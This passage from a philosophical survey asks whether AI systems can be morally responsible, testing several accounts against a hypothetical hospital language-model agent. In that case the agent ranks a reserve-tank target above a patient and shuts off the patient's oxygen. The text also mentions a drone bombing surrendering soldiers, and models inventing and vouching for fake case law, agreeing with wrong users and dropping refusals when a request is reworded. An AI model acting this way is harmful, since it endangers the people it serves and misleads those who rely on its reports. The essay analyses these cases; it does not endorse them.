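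Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for some good or evil if it is the source of it. It is responsible only if it also had the right intentional states, such as knowing what it was doing and meaning to do it. A search-and-rescue dog is accountable for saving a life but not responsible for it, since for the dog the search is a game. Oedipus tried hard not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother, but he did both, so he was accountable for these acts without being responsible for them. HAL, if it meets the three criteria, is also accountable but not responsible.

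They concede that it would be ridiculous to scold a program. We can instead correct it, disconnect it or delete it without a backup, much as anti-virus software repairs, quarantines or deletes an infected file. They do not regard this as punishment.

The weak point is the choice of level. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the method to argue against its inventors by comparing what a user sees with what a designer sees. The user sees a program that seems to act on its own, while the designer sees the table of instructions that controls it. The paper argues that if the program cannot modify that table, it is not a moral agent at the designer's level, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

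Floridi and Sanders deny that the choice of level is arbitrary, because some levels suit a given purpose better than others. In the hospital case, however, this reply supports the critics. People who investigate a patient's death want to prevent another, and they will learn more about how to do that from the program's code than from the security camera.

Still, if seeing the mechanism were enough to remove agency, a complete description of the human brain would remove ours, since it would presumably show that everything a person has learned is part of the brain's state, like the beads in the matchboxes. Agency must therefore depend on what the mechanism does, and not only on whether someone can see it.

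Powers (2013) makes this complaint in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*. He thinks much of the debate has glossed over what must happen inside a computer for it to act morally. In his view, an agent needs reasons of its own, meaning internal states that are about the world and cause its behaviour. A person who kills someone with a deliberate blow differs in these states from one who trips and strikes the same blow by accident, though a camera would not record the difference. Powers is nonetheless sympathetic to machine agency, since he thinks computers could have such states without being conscious.

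Brey (2014) suggests calling technological artefacts "moral factors" instead of moral agents, and this seems the better name for what Floridi and Sanders describe. Accountability, as they define it, adds rather little to causal responsibility, since it requires only that the cause can learn and that the effect matters morally. It is useful to identify the source of a harm without looking for a culprit, as patient-safety investigators try to do, but the term "moral agent" leads people to expect more than this. Floridi and Sanders say, for instance, that a spam filter could count as morally good if it misfiles no more than a percentage of messages that humans agree on, though most people would call meeting that standard quality control.

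### Holding a computer quasi-responsible

Stahl, in *Responsible computers?* (2006), avoids the question of agency by asking what responsibility is for. He regards it as something people ascribe to one another to attach rewards and punishments to outcomes, mainly to deter harmful conduct. On this view, the usual conditions of responsibility matter because a threat deters only someone who can foresee the penalty, fear it and choose to do otherwise.

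Stahl grants that computers have none of these abilities, and he recognizes that most philosophers would reject the inference that computers are responsible because it would be useful if they were. He therefore uses a separate term, *quasi-responsible*, for a computer to which people attribute a harm for the sake of the social results, without asking whether it is an agent. Floridi and Sanders require a system to learn and act on its own before they count it as accountable, whereas Stahl requires only that the people involved agree to treat it this way.

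Stahl's example is the planning software of a large multinational company. It collects data, models markets and shapes decisions that can lead to people losing their jobs, and so many people have worked on it that hardly anyone could trace a decision to an individual. Holding the software quasi-responsible might mean attaching financial liability to it or blaming it publicly so that firms stop using it. Stahl says courts could even sentence it to death, meaning forbid its further use.

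Stahl himself raises the most serious difficulty, that all of this "would translate back into responsibility by our classical subject, the person." A ban on the software harms the shareholders, the vendor and the users, but deprives the software of nothing it cares about. He replies that in complicated cases nobody knows which people to sanction, so it helps to begin with the system, but he insists that this must not excuse the people.

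That is a fair argument for banning dangerous products, but regulators can already withdraw a harmful drug without holding the drug responsible. Stahl's own account of deterrence also counts against him. If the point of responsibility is to influence conduct through threats, the threat must be made to someone who can respond to it, which here is the company.

### Companies, states and free will

Few people think that an oil company is conscious, yet courts fine oil companies and the public blames them for spills. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) thinks we should take this practice at face value. He argues that an organised group can be responsible for what it does if it qualifies as a moral agent, and that its responsibility is not just the sum of its members' responsibility. This matters when a group causes serious harm but no member did enough wrong to account for it.

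In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List extends the argument to machines. Companies and AI systems are both nonhuman, goal-directed agents that make a difference to the social world. He tentatively concludes that an AI system, like a company, could be a responsible moral agent under certain conditions. A moral agent, unlike a merely intentional one, needs some capacity for moral thinking as well as goals.

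*Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019) quotes the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who uses the same comparison to argue for criminal liability. He says that the law decided long ago to treat corporations as if they had life, freedom, body and property, and that it would be unreasonable to decide otherwise for AI systems, because they simulate these human attributes much better than corporations do. This argument is weaker than List's because it relies on resemblance to human beings, which isn't why the criminal law punishes companies. A fine influences a company because people own and run it, but a fine might have no effect on a machine, even one that resembles a human being far more closely than a company does.

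List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a machine could be free enough to be responsible. He holds that something has free will if it meets three conditions: it acts on beliefs and desires in pursuit of goals, it has alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and desires control what it does. As an example of control, he describes raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention controls the movement if he would not have raised his arm without that intention, and would still have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances.

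The condition about alternatives seems hard for a computer to meet, because its circuits may leave only one possible next step. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. The exact state of every circuit may allow only one action, but many circuit states are compatible with the same beliefs and goals, so several actions may be possible given only those beliefs and goals. He thinks the level of beliefs and goals is the relevant one for choice. Economists use that level to explain what shoppers buy, and they still describe purchases as choices even though shoppers' brains obey physical laws.

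List tests whether a system meets the conditions by adapting Dennett's method of seeing how well we can explain something by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett thinks the success of such explanations is what makes something an intentional system, while List treats it as evidence that the system really is an agent, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

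List also sets a stricter test, because an explanation in terms of choice has to be clearly better than one without it. A thermostat fails this test, and so does a chess computer, since we can describe the computer equally well as a rule that assigns a move to each position. Humans pass, and he thinks an AI system would too if it were so complex that no other kind of explanation was feasible in practice.

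List holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. He also thinks AI systems can be agents even though many of them do nothing until someone prompts them. He compares these systems with hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

He considers free will necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, so he does not conclude that a free machine would be responsible. A responsible agent must also be capable of moral cognition, which great apes largely lack, though they plausibly have free will in his sense.

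The comparison with companies gives only limited support to the view that a machine needs no inner life to be responsible. A company's moral thinking takes place in the heads of its directors, lawyers and employees. If a board decides to tolerate a leak of poisonous gas, its members know what it is to be ill or afraid. An AI system has no members who could know this on its behalf. Companies therefore show that something can be responsible without being conscious *as a whole*, but not that it could be responsible with no consciousness anywhere in it.

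List can answer that only the functions matter, since he regards a company and a computer as different hardware for the same sort of agency. He may be right, but his argument then depends on the claim that only functions matter, and thinking about companies will not persuade someone who doubts that claim.

Making free will depend on which explanations are feasible also raises a problem. If researchers one day learned to predict an AI system's behaviour directly from its circuits, it would be strange to say that the system had lost its free will as a result. List can avoid saying so because he treats explanatory success only as evidence of free will. But then our present evidence might mislead us, and we might now be crediting a system with choices only because we do not understand how it works.

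In the 2021 paper, List also suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to that paper, objects that the demand for moral machines is too onerous, because building them is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a transfer of liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. In the hospital case, a contract in which the vendor accepts liability for deaths would ensure that the family receives compensation, but signing it would not make the vendor blameworthy.

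### Doing wrong without feeling anything

Semler argues in the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) that machines could in principle be moral agents but that no existing machine is one. The thesis opens with an imagined extraterrestrial, TJ, that speaks English and gets on with people, although scientists cannot work out what goes on inside it. Some of us would accept TJ as a moral agent because it behaves so much like us, and others would refuse because it is so different. Semler concludes that intuition is unreliable in such cases and that we need criteria based on what an agent can do rather than what it is made of.

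Under Semler's criteria, a moral agent must be capable of intentional action, which requires mental states. It must also be able to respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. The criteria do not include phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something.

Semler then distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A *deontic* moral agent can do something morally wrong, and a *responsible* moral agent can be responsible for having done it. This resembles Porter's distinction between moral agents and morally responsible agents. It implies that an agent could do wrong without being to blame, which Semler thinks helps explain genuine responsibility gaps. A deontic moral agent has to be the kind of thing whose actions we can properly call wrong. This is a stricter requirement than Floridi and Sanders's, on which a dog can be a moral agent because it can be the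 source of good or evil.

Semler argues in a thesis that large language models and systems that learn by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards) have no mental states by either of the two usual tests. One test is whether we do well to interpret a system as having beliefs and aims, and the other is whether it contains the right kind of internal representations. Semler concludes that, without mental states, these systems cannot act intentionally and so are not agents at all. Semler adds that they would in any case have only minimal moral competence, which moral agency requires.

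Semler and List disagree directly on this point. List cites an experiment in which Gurnee and Tegmark found units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates, and he treats it as evidence that such models may represent the world. He also quotes Levinstein and Herrmann's view that whether AI systems have beliefs is largely an empirical matter. But an intentional action needs an aim as well as a belief, and the experiment is better evidence of beliefs than of aims, because a model might represent where a city is without having any aims.

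People who think moral agency requires consciousness will object most strongly to the idea that something can understand morality without feeling anything. They argue that you have to know what suffering is like to understand why it is wrong to suffocate someone. On their view, a machine that felt nothing could put suffering at the top of a list of things to avoid, but it would not understand why suffering belonged there.

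A person born unable to feel physical pain can surely understand that torture is wrong, so understanding a wrong does not require having experienced that particular harm. But such a person has known fear, grief and disappointment, and can reason from these, so the example does not show that someone who had never felt anything could understand that torture is wrong.

Semler concedes that a machine that met every condition of responsibility still could not fill certain roles in the moral community without consciousness. Semler also argues that delegating moral decisions to existing AI systems is wrong, however reliable they are, because it turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. If a program shared out scarce oxygen exactly as a good doctor would, nobody would have *decided* who should receive it. That seems a loss, though a patient might gladly accept it for a better chance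 of survival.

### Resentment and gratitude

In his essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson began his account of responsibility with how people feel about the way others treat them. A stranger who steps on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as one who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the second. Strawson thought that resentment, gratitude and similar feelings are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another, and that to regard someone as responsible is to see them as a fitting target of such feelings.

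These feelings also reflect the difference between an excuse and an exemption. If the stranger did not see your hand, he has an excuse, but you could still resent him on another occasion. If he is two years old or severely deranged, he is exempt, and you take what Strawson called the objective attitude, thinking about how to manage, train or treat him.

This account does not mention consciousness, and it suggests that a machine would be responsible if it became a fitting target of resentment and gratitude in a community. The account may seem to imply that people can make a machine responsible just by blaming it. People already get angry at printers, and in Carro and Lagnado's experiment they readily blamed an AI system that had chosen to hack bank accounts.

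But an account framed in terms of *fitting* targets does not have this consequence. Someone who shouts at a printer and then finds the paper tray empty will usually admit that the anger was silly, and it would have been just as silly if everyone in the office had joined in. Communities can also be wrong about whom they leave out. Slave owners who regarded enslaved people as things to manage were mistaken about them, even when their neighbours agreed.

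The question is harder if the standards themselves change. Suppose that in fifty years nearly everyone resents household machines that let them down, forgives them when they do better, and thinks it cold not to. Strawson held that our practice of holding one another responsible neither needs nor allows an outside justification. If he was right, it is unclear on what grounds anyone could tell these people they were mistaken.

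A defender of Strawson can reply that the community would still resent the machines for what it took to be ill will or indifference, and that it would be wrong if the machines had neither. This is a good reply, but whether a machine can show ill will depends on the machine, not the community, so Strawson's approach does not let us avoid asking what machines are like. Indifference is especially awkward because nobody resents a stone for not caring whether we live or die, while we resent people for it because they could have cared.

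### One language-model agent under the five accounts

Suppose the hospital replaces its oxygen program with an agent running on a current large language model. The agent reads pressure gauges and bed records, messages the staff, and can open and close valves. Its instructions are to keep the reserve tank above a certain level until a delivery arrives in the morning. At three o'clock the level is falling quickly. The agent writes in its working notes that the patient in bed 14 depends on oxygen but that the reserve level takes priority. It closes the valve to bed 14, and the patient dies.

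The ward staff see the agent's messages and what it does with the valves. At their level it is interactive, and it is autonomous because it works through the night without prompting. It also seems adaptable, since it has ordered supplies earlier since a nurse complained last month. Floridi and Sanders would therefore call it a moral agent, accountable for the death but not responsible for it.

An engineer would describe the same agent differently. A language model's numerical parameters typically stay fixed while people are using it, and the nurse's complaint may be kept only as a note that the agent rereads each night. At the engineer's level, the note, like the beads in Menace's boxes, changes the system's state but not its rules, so the system is not an agent. Stahl could hold the system quasi-responsible under either description, provided that banning it would make the wards safer.

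On List's account, the agent's written reasons do not show whether it had free will, because a language model can state reasons that had no influence on what it did. The hospital would have to find out what did influence it. Engineers could rerun the night in a simulation with a full tank, or with an instruction that puts patients first, and see whether the valve stayed open. If the agent's behaviour fitted its information and goals across many such changes, and no simpler explanation worked as well, there would be good reason to say that it had free will while it was running.

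On List's account, an artificial agent would not be responsible unless it was also capable of moral cognition. Current models can produce competent moral arguments when asked, but that does not show that moral considerations guide how an agent operates a valve. The account therefore leaves open whether such an agent is responsible.

According to Semler's thesis, the agent has no mental states, so it did not act and cannot have done anything wrong. The hospital did wrong by leaving such a decision to it. Semler finished the thesis in January 2025, and language-model agents have become much more capable since, so someone would need to repeat the assessment for this hospital's agent. Higher scores on performance tests alone would not change the verdict, because Semler's argument also concerns how engineers produce these systems.

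The patient's family will probably be furious with the agent, and Strawson would ask whether their resentment is fitting. If a night manager had written that note about priorities, it would be damning. But if the staff discover that one more sentence in the instructions would have kept the valve open, most of them will regard the agent as something to repair, which Strawson calls the objective attitude. The family may come to resent whoever set a target for the tank without making an exception for occupied beds. Under our current practice of holding people responsible, resentment toward the agent is not fitting.

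None of the five accounts implies that this agent deserves blame today. Floridi and Sanders call it a moral agent and Semler does not, but they differ largely over what "moral agent" means, since neither account makes the agent responsible. List and Semler disagree more substantially. Both think a moral agent needs mental states but not consciousness, and they differ over whether AI systems show signs of having mental states.

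The simulated nights would provide some evidence about this. If the agent closed the valve when the record listed "bed 14" but not when it listed "bed fourteen", it would be hard to explain its behaviour by its beliefs about the patient, and Semler's verdict would look right. If relevant changes affected its behaviour and trivial ones didn't, it would be harder to deny that the agent had beliefs and aims, though it might still not understand why the patient's death was bad.

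## Views on which machines cannot be responsible

Some philosophers think that the hospital's agent could show every sign of having beliefs and aims and still not be responsible for the patient's death. They disagree about what it would lack, and their answers include a will of its own, feelings, the capacity to suffer punishment, a living body, and the ability to treat some acts as forbidden whatever their benefits. Some of their arguments would rule out responsibility in any machine that could ever be built, while others would rule it out only in certain kinds of machine.

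### Purposes that come from designers and users

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She begins with an account of action that she thinks most moral philosophers share. It has five conditions: an agent with an internal mental state, an outward event such as a movement of the body, a causal link from the state to the event, an effect of the event, and someone whom the effect can help or harm. She grants that computers meet the last four. A signal from a computer can turn off a life-support machine, for example, and so harm the person attached to it. Her argument concerns the mental state:

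1. A moral agent must have mental states, including an "intending to act" that comes from its own freedom.
2. Computers have no mental states, and even if we described some of their states as mental, none would be an intending to act that came from freedom.
3. Therefore computers are not moral agents and never can be.

Johnson explains the intending to act by comparing two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both want to stop her from doing something and have a gun at hand, but only John shoots her. Johnson says the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act. She admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious" but thinks morality would make no sense without it.

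Neural networks might seem to have the same freedom, since even their programmers often cannot predict their behaviour. Johnson replies that we cannot know whether this unpredictability resembles human freedom in the respect that matters. That is a reason for doubt, but it does not support the word "never" in her conclusion, because if we cannot detect the resemblance, we cannot rule it out.

Johnson thinks computers have a kind of intentionality, by which she means that their designers have set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Nobody meant to kill that child, and the mine exploded without anyone's help. But a designer made it explode under pressure, and soldiers chose where to bury it, so she thinks it is a mistake to regard the explosion as a natural event. She says the same about a program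 that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and learns better ways of infecting them. It learns in the way its programmers built it to. If they and the user cannot foresee what it will do, they are taking a risk with other people's property and should be more careful.

Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, agrees with Johnson that present systems, from chatbots to an armed robotic sentry tested between North and South Korea, cannot be morally responsible. But her only reason is that they lack "reflexive autonomy", the ability to deliberate, evaluate their own reasons and act on the result, which a future machine might have.

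In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) offers a version of the argument that does not depend on whether machines have mental states. Suppose that X wants Y to make Z suffer. X might secretly limit Y's options to damaging Z's reputation or emptying Z's bank account. Y can still be responsible for what he picks if he really wants to do it. But if X manipulates Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything except harming Z, Y is not responsible, even though he acts on his own desires and feels free.

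Courtenage thinks design affects every machine in this second way. Designers settle what the machine will seek and how it will rank its options, since otherwise they could not rely on it to serve their purpose. Adding randomness to its choices does not change this, because the randomness is part of the design too. Letting the machine rewrite its own code does not change it either, because the machine would decide what to rewrite by the standards it started with.

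People also get their first aims from others. Parents and teachers train a child for years, sometimes for purposes of their own, and if she later questions what they taught her, she does so with habits of thought that they helped to form. It is hard to see why this should excuse a machine but not her. Courtenage accepts part of this objection. He suggests that outside influence below some threshold, which he does not specify, leaves an agent free enough to be responsible, and that a machine with a very general design might fall below it. He imagines a robot whose designers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how.

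If a designer's influence is a matter of degree, the argument no longer excludes all machines. It also resembles Dennett's test for brainwashing, which was whether the agent can still change its mind for good reasons.

Johnson might insist that freedom also requires that nothing fixed the choice in advance. *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (Zárdai, 2023) answers with an example adapted from Harry Frankfurt. Black is about to shoot Jones. Without Black's knowledge, scientists have put a chip in his brain that will make him shoot if he decides not to. Black shoots Jones without the chip intervening. He could not have done otherwise, but he seems responsible for the shooting. If so, a machine would not be excused just because it could not have done otherwise.

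### Moral zombies and psychopaths

Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that deliberating and understanding both require consciousness, so an unconscious machine could not be a moral agent. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that moral agency specifically requires sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She reasons that a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, that only something that values things can do so, and that only something that feels can value anything. Since algorithms feel nothing, she concludes that they are not moral agents.

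Zombies, in the philosophy of mind, are imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people and behave exactly like them but have no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, insult people and betray its friends as we do, without ever having felt pain, sympathy or guilt. Véliz agrees that we can imagine such a creature doing good and harm, since even a hurricane can do harm, but she thinks the idea of it as a moral *agent* is incoherent. If you tell a zombie that it is standing on your foot and hurting you, it will step off. Véliz doubts that it does so for the reason you gave, because it has never felt pain.

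Véliz takes her view of motivation from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move us to act morally without feelings. On her account, when we consider doing something that might injure someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch. She does not require us to have felt the same pain ourselves.

Some of her supporting arguments fit the software of 2021 better than today's. She says, for instance, that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons. She also says that a programmer who told a robot not to make people cry would have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and then endless others. Current language models don't work from a list of rules and exceptions. They usually get the vaccination case right without a written exception, and they often change an answer when a user argues with them. This doesn't affect her main argument, because a zombie would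 do these things too.

Véliz uses psychopaths to answer people who think that algorithms are not moral agents only because they are not yet intelligent enough. Psychopaths are as intelligent as other people, and some are more intelligent. They can discuss moral arguments, but they show no genuine remorse or sympathy, and Véliz thinks this leaves them unable to appreciate morality. She argues that if intelligence does not make psychopaths moral agents, it will not make machines moral agents either.

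Suppose that a psychopath murders his business partner for the insurance money. He planned the killing, knew that it was illegal and that other people would think it wrong, and could have settled for less money. Most of us would blame him, just as we blame the cold-blooded murderers whom Dennett mentions. If he is guilty, then neither sympathy nor remorse is necessary for guilt.

But the example of the psychopath is a problem for both sides, because he feels pleasure and pain and is therefore sentient by Véliz's definition. If he is not responsible, then responsibility requires moral emotions as well as sentience. If he is responsible, that may be because his own experience of pain gives him a minimal understanding of what he does to other people, which a machine would lack. His case, like that of the person born unable to feel physical pain, does not show what would be true of a being that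 had never felt anything.

Véliz also worries that blaming algorithms will let the people who design and use them escape blame and become reckless. That is a good reason to be careful about what we say after an accident, but it isn't evidence about what machines are like. We could also blame a machine without excusing anybody.

Her argument excludes every machine that feels nothing, however capable, but it would not exclude a sentient one. She thinks machines may one day be so similar to us that we should be cautious about denying that they feel. She thinks such machines would probably need bodies like ours, and that perhaps only biological bodies can feel.

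### Sparrow's elimination of the suspects

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a robotic aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. He stipulates that the machine did not mistake its target and that there was no confusion in its orders. It knew what would happen, and it had reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or wanted to avenge other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow wants to know whom we should charge instead. He argues that there is nobody:

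1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if, because of the kind of weapon it is, nobody can justly be responsible for the deaths that it causes.
2. The programmers of an autonomous weapon are not responsible for what it decides to do.
3. The officer who ordered its use is not responsible for this either.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

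The first premise expresses a minimal respect for the enemy. Sparrow says that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that in the confusion of war we cannot find anyone responsible for some deaths, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result. He includes anti-personnel mines, because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for deciding who will die. Johnson traced the death of the child in the minefield back to the designer and the soldiers. Sparrow and Johnson can both be right, because the soldiers are responsible for laying the mine even though none of them decided that it should kill this child.

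Sparrow argues from the meaning of autonomy that the programmers are not responsible. An autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends, so to that extent, he thinks, no one else is responsible for them. The programmers gave the aircraft rules, but they also gave it the ability to learn and to revise its own beliefs and values, knowing that they would not be able to predict all its actions. Since the aircraft did not malfunction, they cannot be blamed for faulty work.

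By the same principle, the officer is not responsible either. He sent the aircraft into battle but did not tell it to attack surrendering soldiers. The more the machine chooses its own targets, the less responsible he is for those choices. An officer who fires an ordinary long-range missile does not have this excuse.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. As Courtenage summarises the argument, we cannot hold a machine responsible because it cannot suffer punishment in the way that responsibility requires. Even dismantling it would not make it suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with developing it most fully.

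Sparrow's elimination of both the officer and the machine as responsible parties is open to doubt. Sparrow says that autonomy and moral responsibility go together. If the aircraft is autonomous enough to relieve the officer of responsibility, it ought to be responsible itself, and if it is less autonomous, the officer has a weaker excuse. Sparrow expects even very advanced machines to fall in a "grey area" between systems that others determine and full moral agents, but a partly autonomous machine would seem to give the officer only a partial excuse. One agent's autonomy also does not always excuse another, since a person who hires a killer is responsible for the murder even though the killer is too.

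The premise about punishment is also doubtful. Courtenage points out that we punish companies, although a company does not experience being fined. Some purposes of punishment do not require suffering. Dismantling the aircraft would prevent it from killing more prisoners, and retraining it might improve its conduct. But if justice demands that the aircraft suffer as it deserves, these measures could not achieve that.

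More importantly, someone can be guilty even if nobody can punish him, as Superman would be if he broke a promise for fun. A human example is a fanatic who looks forward to prison and execution, so that no available penalty would feel like a punishment to him. Sparrow could answthat the fanatic is at least the kind of being that can suffer. But we can explain why the fanatic is guilty by citing what he knew and what he meant to do, without mentioning what would hurt him. His capacity to suffer might still matter if he could not have understood what he was doing to his victims without it, but that would be Véliz's argument, which does not depend on punishment.

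Sparrow's argument is mainly about future machines. He thought the self-guiding missiles of 2007 raised no new ethical questions, and that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem until the pace of battle made the person a disadvantage. His conclusion would cover any later weapon that could not suffer, however intelligent it was. Zárdai agrees that machines without human-like capacities are not responsible and that nobody can properly punish them. He thinks machines with such capacities could be responsible, and assumes they would also be conscious. But he would still forbid armies to build them, because he thinks it would be cruel to create beings like ourselves to send them to kill and be killed.

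### The argument from a living body

Véliz only suspects that a feeling machine would need a body like ours. Farina (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, connects the body with responsibility by a different route:

1. An agent is morally responsible for an action only if it can be aware of itself as the one performing it.
2. This awareness requires a minimal self, which is a sense that one's experiences are one's own.
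3. In humans and other animals, this sense of ownership usually goes with being able to feel one's own living body.
4. Therefore a responsible machine would need a sense of ownership, and it might need a living body to have one.

Farina's example of the first premise is Eva, who throws a cricket ball through a shop window without being aware that she is throwing it. If we ask her why she did it, she will deny doing it instead of giving a reason. A jury that watched a recording might hold her partly liable in law, but Farina thinks it would be unreasonable to hold her morally responsible. If Eva instead threw the ball because the Mafia was holding her brother and had threatened to hurt him, she may have a good excuse, but she knows what she did and can explain it.

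On the third premise, Farina says only that living cells could be *one way* of giving a machine a sense of ownership. If they were the only way, the conclusion would exclude the hospital's agent and every other program that runs on ordinary computers. She describes two machines that already contain living cells. In 2016 researchers at Harvard built a swimming robot from rat heart tissue and a gold skeleton, and steered it with light. In 2021 another team made "xenobots" out of frog skin cells. These can swim, respond to light and work together in swarms. Farina leaves open whether such machines have a sense of ownership. Their response to light is not much evidence that they do, since street lamps that come on at dusk also respond to light.

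The step from Eva to the minimal self also has a problem. Suppose the hospital's agent records every valve it closes and can distinguish these from the valves nurses close by hand. When the staff ask about bed 14, it replies that it closed the valve itself and gives its reason. Eva could not do this when she was unaware of throwing the ball. Her case therefore shows that a responsible agent must be able to keep track of what it is doing, but not that it must *feel* that the action is its own.

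Farina would probably say that keeping a record is not awareness, because the agent experiences nothing when it consults the record. She acknowledges that the sense of ownership in her account depends on being able to sense, and so on whether machines can have phenomenal consciousness. But then the machine needs consciousness, and a living body matters only if nothing else can produce it. A man who has no feeling below the neck can commit fraud by moving a cursor with his eyes, and he knows that he did it. His case shows that knowing what one has done need not come from feeling one's limbs do it, though he is not a counterexample to Farina's conclusion, because he has a living body.

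### Systems that maximise a score

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) sets consciousness aside and argues that language models cannot respond to norms because of how engineers train them. A norm differs from a rule in that no finite list of instructions can replace it. A programmer can forbid a model to output a certain sentence, but the norm against asserting things without evidence applies to situations nobody has foreseen.

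According to Sarma, a system can respond to norms only if its architecture meets two conditions. The first is *incommensurability*, which requires the system to treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no amount of another good could outweigh them. The second is *apophatic responsiveness*, which requires the system to stop as soon as it detects that it is about to cross such a boundary, without first calculating that stopping has a higher value. Sarma compares a pilot with an autopilot when the instruments contradict each other. The autopilot keeps computing the best course from meaningless data, while the pilot immediately senses that something is wrong and suspends the process. Sarma thinks this sense cannot itself be more reasoning, because a system whose reasoning has gone wrong cannot rely on that reasoning to discover the fault.

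Language models are usually trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict these rankings and gives each answer a single score, and engineers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Sarma argues that this puts accuracy, politeness and safety on one scale. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up whenever pleasing the user is worth 101. Sarma adds that the system never really stops, because a refusal is just another output with a high score. Sarma concludes that language models meet neither condition and are instruments, which bear no responsibility.

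Sarma says that no system whose changes of state are wholly determined by maximising a score can be morally responsible, however large it is and whenever it is built. In Sarma's view, training a model to refuse only changes the scores, and adding a filter only restrains the model from outside. A machine with a different architecture might be capable of responsibility, but Sarma leaves open whether anyone can build one.

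Some evidence supports this view. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked it whether the decisions were real, and it had said they were. Models also tend to agree with users who are wrong, and users can often get around a refusal by rewording a request.

However, the argument is mistaken because how engineers train a model differs from how the model works afterwards. The score guides the changes that engineers make during training. On the ward, the hospital's agent ordinarily has no scoring model to consult. It computes its next words with its trained parameters, and this need not involve calculating what would score highest. A small network can learn to tell odd numbers from even ones by maximising a score, but the finished network does not trade evenness against anything. Training on a single scale might likewise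 produce a model with firm boundaries. Whether it does depends on the particular model. The argument works better against a program that compares the scores of possible actions every time it acts, as a chess computer does.

Sarma makes a very similar distinction to avoid excluding human beings from responsibility. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but we do not calculate how to have the most descendants. We act through mechanisms that evolution produced, some of which can override our desire for a reward. A defender of language models can say the same about training. Sarma therefore needs another reason to exclude trained models, because being the product of a process that maximises something would disqualify humans as well.

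The two conditions also exclude too many people. Sarma holds that a system which gives up a boundary under enough pressure never had a boundary, only a strong preference. By this standard, a building inspector who refuses several small bribes and then accepts a very large one had only a strong preference for honesty. If he would also give up all his other principles under enough pressure, he is not an agent and cannot be to blame, yet he is the sort of person we blame. Sarma would reply that the inspector had the capacity to stop and failed to use it, whereas a machine that yields does so by mathematical necessity. But that reply assumes the difference between people and machines that the argument was supposed to establish, since Sarma takes yielding as evidence that a machine lacks the capacity, but as a person's failure to use it.

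Some of Sarma's own remarks about people support the same conclusion. Sarma says that professionals who must check the output of AI systems under severe time pressure may start to work like optimisers themselves, and can end up "no longer possessing the capacity to halt at all." Elsewhere Sarma says that humans can always recover this capacity. If the first statement is right, then by Sarma's argument an exhausted clerk could lack responsibility for the same reason as a language model. The argument therefore does not establish that trained systems cannot respond to norms, and a reading of its conditions strict enough to exclude them would also exclude many people.

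### The premises in dispute and the evidence on them

The dispute with Johnson and Courtenage is about whether aims that others have given an agent can become its own. Researchers could give a trained system good arguments against one of its aims and see whether it revised the aim, whether the revision lasted, and whether it ever revised an aim in a way its designers had not wanted. They could compare the results with similar facts about people raised in closed communities. Neither kind of evidence can settle how much independence is enough, since this depends on what we think freedom is.

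Véliz's argument depends on the premise that someone who has never felt anything cannot understand or care about harm. She predicts that only sentient agents will be able to identify moral problems for themselves and respond to them adequately. We can partly test this. A machine that handled unfamiliar moral problems as well as thoughtful people do would be evidence against her prediction, provided that we had independent grounds for thinking that the machine felt nothing. Without such grounds, she could take its success as a sign that it was sentient.

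The disputed premise in Sparrow's argument is that only something that can suffer punishment can be guilty. Evidence about which machines suffer would show which ones his argument applies to, but not whether the premise is true. We can test the premise only against our judgments about cases such as the fanatic's.

Farina's argument depends on the premise that knowing what one is doing requires a felt sense of ownership. Some neurological patients insist that one of their arms belongs to someone else. If any of them can still use that arm deliberately and explain what they did with it, then a person can answer for a limb's movements without feeling that they own the limb. These patients would still feel that their thoughts are their own, and that feeling is harder to remove.

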